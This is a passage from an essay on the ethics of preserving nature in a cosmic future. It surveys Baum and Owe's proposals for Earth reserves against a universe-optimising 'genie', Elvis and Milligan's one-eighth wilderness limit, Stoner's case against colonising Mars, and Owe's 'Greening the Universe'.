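Suppose nature is worth 5 and Earth accounts for 4.9 of it, because nearly everything else is lifeless. Without a reserve, if failure is worth 0, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 5%. If Earth is kept as a reserve, the same failure leaves 4.9 points, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. So anyone who values nature mainly for Earth's living things should be much more willing to gamble with the rest of the universe once Earth is safe.

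The reserve does much less to protect against a terrible failure. If the rest of the cosmos could end up at −50, saving Earth lowers the threshold only from about 37% to about 35%, because a reserve can save the forests but does nothing for anyone suffering outside it. It also protects less if the universe has many living planets, because Earth would then hold a smaller share of what people stand to lose.

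### Preserving the whole cosmos

Some environmental philosophers might want to preserve the whole universe, a position Baum and Owe call the cosmic preservation argument. Stars and planets change by themselves, so nobody could keep the universe as it is, but people could refrain from altering it quickly and drastically. Rolston values the natural processes that produce everything in the universe, including life, even in places where they haven't produced any. Others object that it would be parochial to impose values from Earth on places that have nothing to do with us.

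Baum and Owe doubt this argument. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet could be an improvement, and conclude that turning dead planets into Earths, or into something better, is clearly good. The inference is natural and resembles the reversal test. But someone who shares Cohen's loyalty to existing things can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because they would mourn Earth as an existing thing with a history, which an Earth that nobody has created is not.

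Baum and Owe have a stronger reply to anyone who wants to preserve distant landscapes for their beauty. The genie could increase beauty, so beauty can't justify leaving everything untouched. To resist optimisation everywhere, a preservationist has to value the natural processes themselves, or the absence of interference, more than whatever the genie could put there instead. Baum and Owe suggest that this value might be greater on Earth but not in most other places, in which case their plan would be the best outcome and not just a compromise.

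Keeping one galaxy in 20 billion wild would be a trivial loss to the optimisers, but also a trivial gain to a cosmic preservationist who wants to keep them all wild. Both sides could do well only if wildness is worth more when it is scarce, as Hettinger and Throop think, because a single wild galaxy might then be very valuable.

A reserve would also be partly a human creation, because somebody would have to choose its edges, keep the genie out and decide whether to deflect asteroids. Elliot's reply to the objection about national parks applies here, since a boundary doesn't break a forest's continuity with its past. But if the reserve covered only the Solar System, the stars might dim or disappear as machinery surrounded them, and people on Earth would know that somebody had designed everything beyond the boundary. If it covered the whole Milky Way, the sky would look nearly the same to the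 naked eye, because almost everything visible in it belongs to our galaxy.

### More than one reserve

Baum and Owe consider several other ways to divide the universe, including one for an optimiser that learns as it goes. After rebuilding the nearest stars, it might discover a better method and face the Difficult Question again, this time about its own earlier work. It could preserve that work and use the new method only farther out. Repeating this would surround Earth with rings whose design improves with distance. Cohen's view would support the rings, which again shows that it does not favour nature in particular.

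Another version divides the cosmos among people with different values and lets them optimise their own shares. A cosmic preservationist could leave their share alone. That would be much better for them than getting one galaxy, since even 1% of the reachable galaxies would be 200 million.

The version most favourable to nature is "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", in which the optimised cosmos has holes, like a Swiss cheese, where alien civilisations and other places of special value are kept as reserves. If one star in a million had a living planet, sparing every such system would put about 0.0001% of stars off limits to the optimisers. The proposal fits the earlier conclusion that a reef is worth more than a moon, because it protects places for what they contain rather than for being untouched. It would leave the animals on those planets to suffer as they do now, unless somebody helped them.

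Baum and Owe also ask what should happen if aliens turn out to have better values than ours. The optimiser might then rebuild its regions by the aliens' standard, though it isn't clear how anyone could recognise a better standard without already sharing it. The possibility of rebuilding is one more reason to leave large regions alone at first, since nobody would have to rebuild those.

### Leaving seven-eighths of the Solar System

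In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan argue that people should use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's resources. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the iron in Earth's known ore reserves.

Their main reason is that people are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly too late. If use grows by 3.5% a year, they estimate that people will reach one-eighth after about 400 years and use up everything 60 years later. At that rate, use doubles about every 20 years, so it grows about a million-fold over 400 years. Three more doublings, from one-eighth to a quarter, a half and the whole, take another 60 years. But the dates are very sensitive to the growth rate. At 1% a year, use doubles about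 every 70 years, so reaching one-eighth would take about 1,400 years and the last three doublings about 210.

The argument doesn't extend well to other galaxies, because nothing can travel faster than light, so growth there can't stay exponential. If settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, and we ignore the expansion of space, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of the time. Halfway through, they will have covered one-eighth of the final volume. They would then have as long to reconsider as they had already spent travelling, which might be billions of years.

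The one-eighth limit guards against people using too much by accident. It would protect dead asteroids whether or not they have value of their own, and it is no reason to object to a civilisation that has thought carefully and decided to use more. For someone whose values add up without limit, keeping seven-eighths of the universe wild would also lose 87.5% of its potential value, while keeping one galaxy wild would lose a negligible fraction.

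In *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017), the American philosopher Ian Stoner defends a stricter rule for one planet. He appeals to two principles that he thinks people already accept. One restricts destructive methods of scientific research, and the other concerns how people should behave in a wilderness. If living on Mars breaks these principles, terraforming it, which means changing its air and climate until Earth life can survive there, would break them far more seriously. The scientific principle is persuasive while there are unanswered questions about Mars, such as whether anything ever lived there, but it weakens as researchers answer them. The wilderness principle could apply forever, but it relies on people feeling roughly the same about a cold, lifeless desert as they do about a forest. Many may feel that way about Mars, which they can name and see in the sky, but not about the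 billionth planet like it.

### Filling the universe with ecosystems

Someone who loves nature might want people to create much more of it instead of staying on Earth. The environmental philosopher Owe takes this view in *Greening the Universe* (2022), which argues for expanding into space for the sake of ecosystems. Owe defines global catastrophes as disasters for Earth's whole living system, not only for humans. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the paper describes "a universe of weird and beautiful Earths", in which people would establish ecological communities on other planets or on new bodies built to hold them. Earth's ecosystems would inspire these communities, which would then evolve in their own directions to suit their surroundings. The paper tentatively proposes filling the universe with them as a moral objective.

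In this plan, nature is the model for an optimised future, but the plan does not involve leaving things as they are. Like the dead planets the genie might seed, the new worlds could become wild once people stepped back, but only in Booth's synchronic sense.

The plan offers less to people who want to spare nature mainly out of caution. Life on other planets would be very hard to remove, and it might spread wild animals' suffering on an enormous scale. Keeping Earth's reefs and forests requires only a reserve, and leaves people free to decide about other planets once they know more about what fish experience.
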